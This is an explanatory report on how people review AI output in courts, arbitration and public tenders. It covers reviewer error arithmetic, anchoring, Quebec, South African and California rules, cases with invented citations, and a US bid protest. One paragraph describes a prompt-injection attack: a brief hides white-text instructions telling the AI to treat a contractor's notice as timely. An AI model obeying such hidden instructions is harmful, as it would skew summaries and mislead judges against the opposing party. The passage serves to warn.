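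Reviewers need enough time, but extra time alone does not make them accurate. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study researched each question for about 20 minutes and still did no better than the AI. Research attorneys in Los Angeles have too little time, with about four minutes for a 55-page file. Every extra minute of review reduces what the tool saves, and that loss is easy to calculate.

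A reviewer who receives only a score, as OQ's lender did, can accept or reject it but cannot check it. The best evidence for giving reviewers access to the source material comes from the Los Angeles trial, where links to the original pages helped most with facts that are slow to find and quick to confirm. Building these links is a one-time expense, but confidential files need controls on who can open them. Links also encourage people to read only the cited page, when a proviso on the next page might reverse its meaning.

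### Forming a view first

A judge or evaluator can reduce anchoring by reaching a provisional view before seeing the AI's. Martin (2026), who runs a legal AI company, warns lawyers in *The AI Law Professor* that once they accept an AI first draft, everything they do afterwards is editing, and they have let the AI choose the theory of the case. He suggests first asking the AI for three different ways to frame the problem, each with its best argument and worst weakness, and telling it not to write a draft yet.

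Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge, would build the same idea into the software. The software would ask the judge to frame the issue, then show this framing beside the parties' versions, so that a judge who had copied one side's brief might notice. It would also record which way the judge leaned after a first reading and show this again at the end.

Nobody has tested either proposal on judges, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports a relevant experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Recording findings first therefore seems to reduce over-reliance on the AI but increase under-reliance,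 which is worthwhile when the tool is mediocre or when missed errors are especially harmful.

Forming a view of an X-ray takes little time, but in the hospital dispute it could mean reading thousands of pages. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to form their own view first only on the points that matter most. In the waste tender, evaluators could score the service plans, worth 50% of the marks, before they see any AI scores, and let the AI score emissions first. Dominguez Braswell warns that writing down a first instinct might harden it, and that a system that stores a judge's early leanings holds a record as sensitive as the judge's private notes.

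### How many errors does checking remove?

Suppose an AI tool extracts N facts from a record and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer checks a share s of the facts against their sources and catches a share d of the errors among them. The expected number of errors left is:

errors left = N × e × (1 − s × d)

In a hypothetical case, a tool extracts 400 facts and gets 3% of them (12) wrong. A careful check takes four minutes per fact and catches 90% of the errors, while a quick one takes one minute and catches 60%. The quick check's time and catch rate are close to those in the emissions experiment, where people spent just under a minute on each figure.

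| Review | Facts checked | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Careful check of a quarter | 100 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Quick check of everything | 400 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Careful check of everything | 400 | 26.7 | 1.2 |

The second and third reviews take the same time, but the quick one leaves about half as many errors. A careful check that catches 90% of errors removes more errors per hour than a quick one that catches 60% only if it takes less than one and a half times as long.

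But the facts are not equally important. If only 40 of them could change the outcome, about 1.2 of the errors should be among those 40, and checking them carefully would cut this to about 0.1 in under three hours. This beats every other option in the table if the reviewer knows which 40 facts matter. But if the list comes from the AI's own account of the issues, one mistake in that account can make the check useless.

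The formula also leaves out errors the reviewer introduces. If someone quickly checking all 400 facts wrongly changes 1% of the 388 accurate ones, this adds nearly four errors and brings the total to 8.7. That almost eliminates the advantage over carefully checking a quarter of the facts, if the careful checker makes no such mistakes.

All of this takes less time than reading the record. Skimming the hospital dispute's 9,000 pages at the Los Angeles annotators' pace would take 38 hours, and reading them at two minutes a page would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. The quick check of 400 facts takes much less time than either. The careful check of everything is harder to defend, because with 11 more hours the reviewer could skim the whole record and perhaps notice something the tool had left out.

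### Searching for omissions

The formula does not count omissions because N includes only the facts that the tool extracted. If the hospital record contains 450 important facts and the tool found 400, the formula gives zero remaining errors for a reviewer who checks all 400 perfectly, but 50 facts are still missing, whatever the values of s and d.

A reviewer can look for omissions by reading a random sample of the record and checking whether the AI's account leaves out anything important. Lawyers run a similar check, called an elusion test, on documents that software has marked as irrelevant. Suppose the tool missed 20 important pages in a 9,000-page record. A reviewer who reads 900 random pages has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), which would be enough to show that the tool is unreliable. But if it missed only one page, and that page decides the case, the chance is 10%.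 Sampling therefore lets an institution judge whether to trust a tool, but gives a party little protection against a single decisive omission.

At the annotators' pace, reading those 900 pages takes about four hours. Other searches are quicker but narrower. A reviewer can ask the tool for evidence against its conclusion, or ask each party what the summary has left out, as the American Arbitration Association does. Another option is the software that the Commission would exempt, which compares a judge's finished draft with the file. It suits this purpose because the judge has already formed a view by then, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. None of these methods has the kind of experimental support that citations have.

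### Planted errors and logs

Reviewers may become worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this with simple images in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People looking for a particular kind of object missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. The effect could well be weaker for legal documents, but if it applies at all, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a good tool's errors than they did in experiments where a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong.

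Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Courts and purchasing offices could plant false facts in the same way, which would also give them an estimate of d. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, d is about 60%. If the reviewer also finds seven real errors, the tool probably made about 12 (7 ÷ 0.6), so roughly five remain. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate of d is rough, and the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. The estimate is also too high if the planted errors are easy to spot, such as swapped digits, and the real ones are subtle.

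Testing reviewers by planting errors in live files takes someone who knows the file to write convincing errors and someone to make sure every one is removed. A planted error that survived into a judgment would be a scandal. Courts would be safer testing reviewers on copies of closed files, though people probably concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

Keeping a log is cheaper. A useful log records the model version, the AI's original output, the final text, each change and acceptance, and which sources the reviewer opened. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human was involved, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep system-generated logs for at least six months. There is little evidence that logs make reviewers more accurate, but they help when a party, an auditor or an appeal judge later wants to know what happened.

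A log can show that a reviewer opened page 212 but not that they understood it, and staff who know that managers count clicks will click more. Requiring reviewers to explain only the items they change discourages changes, so it is fairer to ask for a short reason on a random selection of items, whether the reviewer accepted or changed them.

### What a low override rate proves

Managers often look at how frequently reviewers change the AI's output. If f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, the override rate is:

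override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

A low override rate proves neither that reviewers are inattentive nor that the tool is excellent. Reviewers in two offices could each override 2% of outputs, with every override correcting an error. In the first office, the tool is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every error. In the second, the tool is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers catch a tenth of its errors, so 18% of the final results are wrong.

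Telling the two offices apart requires an independent estimate of e or d. Planted errors can provide one, and so can having experts redo a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. The Los Angeles court had granted every request in the sample, and only the researchers' re-examination of the files showed that it should have refused some.

A low rate of disagreement can still matter legally. In the SCHUFA case, banks almost always refused low scorers, and the judges took this as evidence that the score played a determining role. They did not ask whether the scores were accurate or whether bank staff had thought carefully. An institution that defends its tool by saying that experienced reviewers almost never disagree with it could be supplying evidence that the tool makes the decisions.

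### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Agencies can then justify adopting flawed or controversial tools on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes, and both agencies and suppliers can shift the blame when nobody does.

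Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before it adopts the tool. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process that could reject the tool.

The EU has since addressed part of this problem by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and risk management as well as oversight. Adding a reviewer does not exempt them. UK data protection law is more exposed to Green's criticism, because its special safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved. Someone whose case an official reviewed carelessly could therefore have fewer rights than someone whose case no official saw, unless they can prove that the review was not meaningful. This gives organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers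 do.

Another reply is that people sometimes improve on the tool. The Los Angeles students slightly outscored the AI alone, though perhaps by chance, and bail judges did not adopt the additional mistakes of a US risk tool. These results weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they support the demand for evidence, because finding out took a trial in each case.

Defenders of oversight can also point out that the alternative to a flawed tool may be a flawed human process. Even without AI, the same Los Angeles court was granting judgments it should have refused, so a tool whose reviewers miss many errors might still be an improvement. Green's test can account for this if the agency compares the tool and its reviewers with current practice rather than a perfect judge.

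The hardest practical problem for Green's proposal is that the tools keep changing. A city council might approve a scoring tool after a careful trial, and the supplier might replace the underlying model three months later. The new model will probably be more accurate, but it may make kinds of errors that the reviewers in the trial never had to catch. The agency would have to repeat at least part of the trial after each major update, and a small purchasing office may not have the staff to do that.

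## What do courts and arbitration bodies require of a decision-maker who uses AI?

A rule much older than the GDPR or the AI Act also forbids judges and arbitrators to hand their power to decide a dispute to anyone else, and it applies when they use AI. In April 2026 a Quebec judge applied the rule to an arbitrator who appeared to have used AI, and annulled the award.

### The rule against delegating a decision

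The case was the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a company that provides adult care in Montreal, claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority for beds it had made available between 2019 and 2022. Its contract allowed 90 days to put a disagreement in writing, but Osman's association sent its notice nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. The award relied on an article that nobody could find, and on three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award that did not exist.

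Osman and its association first argued that the deadline was illegal. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because Quebec courts cannot annul an award for a mistake of law unless the result itself conflicts with public policy. A higher court had also upheld a similar notice clause in a construction contract, so the arbitrator had cited invented cases for a point close to one that real authority supported.

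Justice Sheehan annulled the award anyway, on the ground that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects only their own opinions.

The duty to give reasons supports the same conclusion. Justice Sheehan quoted an observation in an earlier judgment that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. If AI writes the reasons, the decision-maker loses this check, even if they reached the conclusion alone.

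The rule allows help from research assistants, clerks, translators and colleagues, as long as none of them takes over the drafting. Canadian courts have also accepted the use of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays immigration applications to the officers who decide them, where the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions. But Chinook contains no AI and recommends no result, so these cases give little guidance on draft judgments. Lawyers distinguish between considering an output, which means having it in front of you while deciding, and relying on it, which means basing the decision on it.

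The health authority objected that no expert had proved that the arbitrator used AI. Justice Sheehan replied that civil cases require proof only on a balance of probabilities. Because all the legal authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning were false, the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to review the result.

The false citations are strong evidence that the arbitrator checked nothing, but weaker evidence that he or she delegated the decision to AI. An arbitrator could produce the same footnotes by deciding a case alone, writing the argument and then asking a chatbot for supporting precedents. Either way, Osman received reasons whose legal support nobody had checked, which seems a firmer basis for annulment than a guess about who made the decision.

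Under the ruling, an award can be set aside if the arbitrator cites an invented precedent, even for a sound rule, whereas an award normally stands if the arbitrator misreads a real one. This is odd but defensible, because people who choose arbitration accept the risk that the arbitrator will be wrong, but not the risk that the arbitrator will skip the work. Justice Sheehan left open the possibility that an award would survive if AI played a minimal role or was used on a less important issue.

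### Quebec's strict line

Four months after that ruling, Quebec's courts adopted common guidelines for judges, published as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under the guidelines, which are formally a recommendation, judges should not use AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any of the reasons. In the accompanying press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges declared that AI cannot do the work of judging "même en partie" (even in part).

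Quebec's judges may still have AI build a chronology from events they have already identified, search a specific document, or write a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, provided they check everything against the source. The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible. In the hospital dispute, "the site manager said that the roof leaked on 3 March" would be descriptive, while "the key evidence on the roof is the site manager's" would be normative.

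For chronologies, this approach works better than the European Commission's proposal to leave chronology tools outside the high-risk rules, because the judge chooses the events. It works less well for summaries, because even a descriptive summary leaves things out, and the judge can check what was left out only against the transcript. The guidelines require that check but concede that it can cancel out the time saved.

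Confidentiality rules out most of the remaining uses. Judges should not give AI tools draft judgments, notes on a pending case or any legally protected information. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. Quebec's courts have no approved AI tool of their own, so a cautious judge could currently use AI for hardly any of the permitted tasks in a real case.

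The checklist also covers whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they kept a record of it. Dominguez Braswell wants to build this safeguard against anchoring into software, but here it depends on each judge's discipline, and judges are free to ignore the checklist.

The guidelines also warn that a party's document may contain hidden instructions to the AI, which ordinary checking can miss. For example, a contractor's brief could include a line in white text telling the software to treat the contractor's notice as timely. A judge reading the page would not see the line, and the AI's summary would slightly favour the contractor.

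### Rules that rely on checking

South African judges have more freedom, partly because the country has no national policy yet. A judges' conference in July 2026 resolved to complete a draft, which the judiciary was still finalising when ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported on it. The fullest statement so far is Judge Ingrid Opperman's in the High Court case *FJL v TGO* (2026).

Judge Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". He reviewed practice in the UK, Canada, Australia and the US and found that courts generally accept AI for summarising, research, editing, administration and drafting support, provided a judge verifies the output and remains responsible for it. This differs from Quebec's position most on drafting.

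The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which South Africa's acting judges are invited to consult, takes a similar approach. Under it, judges are personally responsible for everything they issue in their own name and should not put confidential information into public AI systems. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said ChatGPT had been "jolly useful" for summarising an area of law while he was drafting a judgment. Quebec's guidelines would probably advise against this, since the summary is part of the legal analysis.

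The National Center for State Courts, a US non-profit, sorts AI uses by the risk they pose to people's constitutional rights. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, the center rates drafting opinions as a moderate risk, which calls for active checks of accuracy, and automated decisions about prison or family relations as unacceptable. But most US state courts are more restrictive in practice, as 70% still prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business.

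Brazil has gone further than the US. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025; unrelated to the Pakistani assistant of the same name) describes how Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI for core judicial work. Their rules ban some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and require safeguards for risky ones. Brazil has the highest rate of litigation in the world, so its courts have more to lose from a strict ban.

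The Council of Europe has drafted guidelines under which people are guaranteed access to a human judge and the output of generative AI is never binding. The second principle achieves little by itself, because a draft judgment isn't binding until a judge signs it, and a judge can sign one without reviewing it carefully.

### California and the arbitrators

California's SB 574 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part" of their decision-making process to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first make appropriate disclosures to the parties. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), after the state Assembly passed it 75 to 0 (law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *SB 574 Advances*, 2026).

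Lawyers in California must now verify AI output and tell the court when they have used AI in a document they submit. An earlier version of the bill, SB 574, would also have required judges to disclose when they or their staff had relied on AI to research or draft a ruling. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) explains, legislators agreed instead to instruct the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepared for them, and should "consider" disclosing AI use in content for the public.

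Lawyers have to tell the judge about AI use in a brief, but judges don't have to tell lawyers about AI use in a ruling. This already affects litigants, because the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk for judges, made by a company called Learned Hand. The Act that became law bars arbitrators from delegating decisions to AI but, for judges, only orders a review of the standard. R Street Institute had described the bill as imposing the ban on judges.

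The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. The Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*, a commentary on the proposed text, predicted that the bill would make the association's AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California, where, as of July, the tool could not issue binding awards anyway. The AI's "preliminary decision" is hard to reconcile with a ban on delegating any part of the process. The association could answer that a human arbitrator still makes the only decision that counts, but that reading would give the words "any part" very little effect.

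Justice Sheehan annulled the Quebec award because the arbitrator had departed from the procedure the parties had agreed to. Parties who choose an AI-led arbitration have consented to an AI draft, so the same argument would be much weaker for them. They could still object if the human arbitrator signed the draft without reviewing it.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, published a guideline on AI in 2025. It lets arbitrators use AI but advises them not to delegate tasks such as legal analysis to it if this could influence their decisions. It also encourages them to consult the parties about using AI, and not to use it if the parties disagree. The guideline doesn't bind arbitrators unless the parties or the tribunal adopt it.

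| | AI summaries of the record | AI drafting of reasons | Telling the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec judges | Descriptive only, fully checked | Not recommended | No duty |
| South African judges, in Judge Opperman's account | Accepted if checked | Drafting support accepted if checked | No national rule yet |
| California judges | Allowed if checked | Allowed if checked | Should consider it |
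| California arbitrators | Unclear, since "any part" of deciding is off limits | Barred if it amounts to delegation | Required before relying on AI information from outside the record |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators | To be avoided if it could influence the decision | To be avoided | Encouraged to consult |

### When a ruling cites cases that do not exist

*FJL v TGO* began as a dispute between divorced parents. The father had agreed to pay for private school, stopped paying, and then asked the court to let him move the two children to a public school. An acting judge refused and ordered him to keep them where they were. The judge later ruled that the order would apply while the father tried to appeal.

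Shortly before a hearing on that second order in May 2026, the father's lawyers sent the judges a list of errors in it. The mother's lawyers agreed it was accurate, and a law librarian and a court researcher confirmed it. At least 11 citations were fictitious or materially inaccurate. Some named a real case but gave the reference for a different one, and others attributed a quotation to the wrong judgment. One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, did not exist, although the acting judge had cited it in five paragraphs. The acting judge had also attributed some of the incorrect references to the mother's junior barrister, but both sides agreed that she had not supplied them.

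All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two found it correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, thought an AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*, but made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain. Judge Opperman decided the matter again using real law and reached the same result. If the evidence had shown that a machine was the true decision-maker, Judge Opperman would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute.

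India's Supreme Court adopted a much harsher rule on 2 July 2026, in a case where a company tribunal had relied on invented precedents. Judge Opperman quotes the court as saying that such a ruling "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material affected it only indirectly. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside and sent the case back for a fresh decision.

These remedies differ partly because the courts had different powers. The South African judges could decide the matter again on the facts, so they could fix the error without making the family start over. Justice Sheehan could not reconsider the merits of an arbitral award, only annul it or leave it alone. The judge acknowledged that a flawed ruling might survive an ordinary appeal if its result was correct.

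India's rule is easier to apply, because nobody has to prove that the judge used AI or that the fake case affected the outcome. It also gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it mainly harms the winning party, who did nothing wrong. Under that rule, the school order would have been set aside even though three judges thought it was right, and the children's places would have been in doubt again halfway through the school year. When a higher court can quickly decide a case afresh, the South African remedy seems fairer.

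Litigants also exposed the best-known American cases. R Street Institute reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out allegations that nobody had made, misstated case outcomes and invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025, both judges attributed the errors to AI use in their chambers, by a law clerk in one case and an intern in the other. California's standard is right to include material that others prepare, because a rule that covers only what judges do themselves would miss some of the most likely mistakes.

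In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), a Canadian Press story, this added to the urgency of writing the guidelines. The story does not name the judge or report any consequence for the judge or the ruling.

Judge Opperman considers an invented authority worse in a judgment than in a lawyer's brief, because an opponent can check a brief before the judge relies on it. Nobody outside the judge's chambers normally checks a judgment before it takes effect. Judges could reduce this risk by telling the parties about any authority they plan to rely on that neither side has cited, and inviting comments. That would add a few days to some cases but would catch invented precedents, whether they came from AI or a careless clerk.

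### Disclosed and suspected uses of AI

In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African judgment of August 2026, Judge Wentzel-Thompson decided whether a bank could repossess a Mercedes. The account was R98,204.30 in arrears, but Masina argued that the bank had not credited some manual payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile Masina's payment records with the bank's ledger, concluded that the bank had credited the payments, and ordered Masina to return the car. According to ITWeb, the judge disclosed the use of ChatGPT in the judgment and claimed to have "interrogated this reconciliation" and found it accurate.

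Under Quebec's guidelines, the judge should have matched the payments to the ledger without AI, because the parties disputed whether they matched. The task does suit AI in one sense, since a person can check each line in seconds. The judge disclosed the use of AI in the judgment, when Masina could no longer comment on the reconciliation except by appealing. The judge could have avoided this by sending both sides the table before ruling, much as a court would let them respond to an accountant's report.

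In the British tax case *Evans v HMRC*, Judge McNall disclosed a narrower use of AI. The judge treated its summaries of the documents as first drafts, checked them and did no legal research with AI. The judiciary provides the tool, a version of Microsoft's Copilot, on its own system, which is safer for confidential papers than a public chatbot.

In *LaPaglia v Valve*, an arbitrator was suspected of using AI but had not disclosed any use. The arbitrator ruled for Valve, a video game company, in a 29-page award issued 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays of 2024. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award in April 2025. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the petition alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also contained facts that were not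 in the record, such as Chinese competition in gaming.

LaPaglia also relied on a ChatGPT response saying that AI had probably written the award, which is one reason why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, called the claim "iffy". ChatGPT had already proved unreliable in a South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, in January 2025. Judge Bezuidenhout asked it about a case that a lawyer had cited and the court could not find, and it wrongly answered that the case existed and was relevant. Newer tools that search legal databases would do better at checking whether a case exists, but they cannot establish who wrote an award.

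The facts from outside the record are better evidence, although a person who follows the games industry could have supplied them from memory. The court did not weigh any of this evidence or decide whether an arbitrator may draft an award with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, it dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount at stake was below $75,000.

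### What happens to the judge or arbitrator

Judge Opperman regarded the false citations in *FJL v TGO* as a prima facie case of professional misconduct and decided to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. Acting judges are practising lawyers who sit temporarily and remain under the council's authority while they do. Judge Opperman refused to ask the acting judge for an explanation in private, reasoning that it should go to a body that can investigate it openly. The other two appeal judges did not join this part of the ruling.

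Judge Opperman is more cautious than some commentators, including Nzimande in *Judges under AI scrutiny*, who have written that acting judges are beyond the reach of the judicial disciplinary system. The law on judicial discipline covers acting judges, and the Judicial Conduct Committee has dealt with complaints against some of them. But the procedure for removing judges was designed for permanent ones, and the disciplinary gap is widest once an acting judge's term has ended. It is easier not to appoint the person again, but that leaves no public finding and doesn't protect their future clients.

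Nzimande argues that the acting judge should answer for the citations even though the order was correct, because other courts may rely on a published judgment. This argument is persuasive, and the referral does not harm the parents. The case also shows the limits of a warning, because the acting judge's division of the High Court trains its acting judges not to rely on AI for citations.

Elsewhere, the consequences have been mild. Justice Sheehan ordered the parties in Quebec to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days and did not penalize the previous one. R Street Institute notes that US judges face few formal consequences for AI errors, while lawyers who make the same mistakes face sanctions.

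### Strict bans or permission with checks

A strict ban is difficult to enforce. In 2024, several judges of Quebec's Superior Court were already using AI on their own, without supervision (Superior Court of Québec, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). The court responded with a controlled trial from December 2025 to March 2026, in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised AI agents for tasks such as translation, writing and legislative research (Superior Court of Québec, full report, 2026). The trial was also meant to include help with draft judgments (Millán, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, 2025). Five months after it ended, the guidelines advised judges not to give AI their draft judgments, even for proofreading.

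That reversal makes sense if the worry is confidentiality, because the trial ran on a system the court controlled and judges now have only outside tools. But judges who found the trial useful will be tempted to use those tools. Without an approved tool, judges will probably use AI less overall but hide a larger share of that use.

Enforcement also depends on luck, because apart from voluntary disclosures, nearly all of these cases came to light when somebody looked up a citation. If a judge adopts an AI's analysis and every citation is real, the parties have nothing to find. As models invent fewer citations, this evidence will become rarer even if judges rely on AI more. Permissive rules have the same weakness, since outsiders can't see whether a judge checked the output, but they give judges less reason to hide their use of AI.

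The legal protection of judges' deliberations makes proof even harder. Parties generally can't demand a log of what the AI produced and what the judge changed, because it would reveal those deliberations. The technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck told ITWeb that judges should disclose when AI helps to resolve a dispute about evidence, and keep a record of the inputs, output, model and checks. A court could seal that record and let only an appeal court or disciplinary body open it. The parties would then know which tool the judge had used and for what, without seeing the judge's deliberations.

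Voluntary disclosure puts honest judges at a disadvantage, because admitting to using ChatGPT gives the losing party a ground of appeal. A rule that applies to everyone, such as the one California's legislators dropped, would remove this disadvantage. But almost all legal research software now contains some AI, so a rule that covers every use would add the same standard sentence to every judgment. Requiring disclosure only when AI summarises evidence, analyses an issue or drafts reasons would be more informative.

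Confidentiality is a weaker argument for a complete ban on AI than some of the legal writing suggests. Justice Sheehan stated that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may reappear in answers to other users. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) repeats this as if it applied to all AI. The risk is real with some public chatbots, but it depends on the provider's terms and settings. Quebec's guidelines treat the risk this way and advise judges to make sure the tool cannot use their data for training.

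The main drawback of a strict rule is delay. Staff shortages affected 68% of US state courts in the past year, and the AI assistant that sped up Pakistan's courts did some work for which Quebec discourages using AI. Careless use of AI also causes delay. Osman waited more than eight months after the award for a court to annul it, then had to start again with a new arbitrator on a claim that the health authority first refused in 2021.

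The strongest argument for Quebec's position is that writing reasons exposes bad decisions. Experienced judges believe this, and it fits the evidence that people become more confident in an AI's answer after reading its arguments. But nobody has tested whether judges who write their own reasons correct a wrong first impression more often than judges who edit an AI's draft. Until somebody does, a reasonable compromise is to let AI do work that a judge can check line by line, such as the car payments, but not assess credibility or write the reasons in contested cases.

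The claim that AI damages public trust is also less certain than the courts assume. Ferrari and colleagues cite a US study in which, when AI was involved in a decision, Black participants rated judges' legitimacy and fairness notably higher than White and Hispanic participants did. People who expect bias from a human judge may see AI as a check on it.

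## What happens when a losing bidder challenges an AI-assisted award?

A public buyer has to document how it chose the winner and hand the documents over if a losing bidder sues. This puts the bidder in a better position than a party who suspects that AI wrote a court ruling, who rarely sees what the software produced because judges deliberate in private. In September 2026 a US court ruled that the buyer's documents can include an AI tool's evaluations of the bids, even if the buyer says it ignored them. TRAX International, which had complained about the AI, still lost its case.

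### How a bid challenge works

A company that loses a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO must decide within 100 days, and formally it only recommends what the agency should do. The court can order the agency to stop or to evaluate the bids again. A company that loses at GAO can still go to the court, as TRAX did.

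GAO and the court ask whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria and the law. They do not rescore the bids, so a bidder who merely disagrees with its marks will lose. In the waste tender, a firm that got 6 out of 10 for its service plan would lose if it argued only that the plan deserved an 8. It would have a real case if the panel marked it down for having no spare lorries when page 40 of its bid lists six.

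The court normally decides from the administrative record, which the agency files and which contains the documents officials had before them when they made the decision. The judge looks there for an explanation of the result, and evaluators don't usually testify. If the agency leaves a document out, the judge and the bidder may never learn that it exists.

The bidder also has to show prejudice, meaning that the error could have changed who won. In the waste tender, a two-point error on emissions is too small to change the winner, so Bid B could prove one and still lose its challenge. Bidders who are right about a mistake regularly lose for this reason. On 2 December 2026 the Court of Federal Claims rejected a protest over a $152 million sale of military electronic scrap (Setty, 2026, *Judge Rejects Protest Over $152M Military Scrap Sale*). The agency's evaluation had been irrational, but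 the protester did not show that this was why it lost the deal.

Many US agencies don't publish numerical weights. They tell bidders that one factor is "significantly more important" than another, and the award authority then explains in writing why one bid is worth more than the rest. Nobody can recalculate that judgement, so whether an error prejudiced the losing bidder depends heavily on what the award authority wrote.

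### The Army's choice at White Sands

In May 2025 the Army invited bids to provide engineering support for tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and three companies responded in time. Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that already held the contract, won. The table uses figures from GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) to compare the evaluations of Southwest and TRAX.

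| Factor | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
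| Evaluated cost | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

An evaluation board wrote up the strengths and weaknesses, and the award authority compared the bids. He thought Southwest Range's technical superiority was worth a premium of $29.4 million, or 7.0%, over TRAX's price. The Army had told bidders that the non-cost factors together mattered significantly more than cost.

TRAX protested to GAO on several grounds, including a challenge to the single weakness in the table. The board had criticised TRAX for planning to manage the handover of existing staff by mirroring the range's own organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, and not in the section about staff. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake but called the error harmless.

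GAO agreed with the Army on 14 May 2026. The award authority had listed the weakness when he summarised the two bids, but when he explained why Southwest Range's was better, he discussed its strengths and did not mention the weakness. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, which counted for much less than management and staffing. GAO concluded that he had not relied on the weakness, so removing it would not have helped TRAX.

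This is probably right if the other findings were sound. Southwest Range had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, and deleting a weakness would not change that. But GAO inferred what influenced the award authority from what he chose to write down. It did not ask whether TRAX's "Good" would have become "Outstanding" without the weakness, or whether he would then have thought the premium worthwhile.

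GAO took the same approach to another complaint, that the Army had given Southwest Range credit for contracts its affiliates had performed. It said that even if this was improper, the award authority had not cited those contracts in his comparison. On this reasoning, an award is safer when the award authority writes less about a doubtful finding.

GAO's decision does not mention AI, but it shows how a reviewer can check a finding without knowing who or what wrote it. The board gave Southwest Range a significant strength for promising to keep all of the existing workforce, and TRAX pointed to a 97% figure in its rival's bid. GAO went back to the bid and found that 97% was the share of staff Southwest Range had retained when it began the previous contract in 2019. The promise for the new contract was 100%, so the finding stood. A reader or a language model could easily confuse the two figures.

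### The allegation of a hallucination

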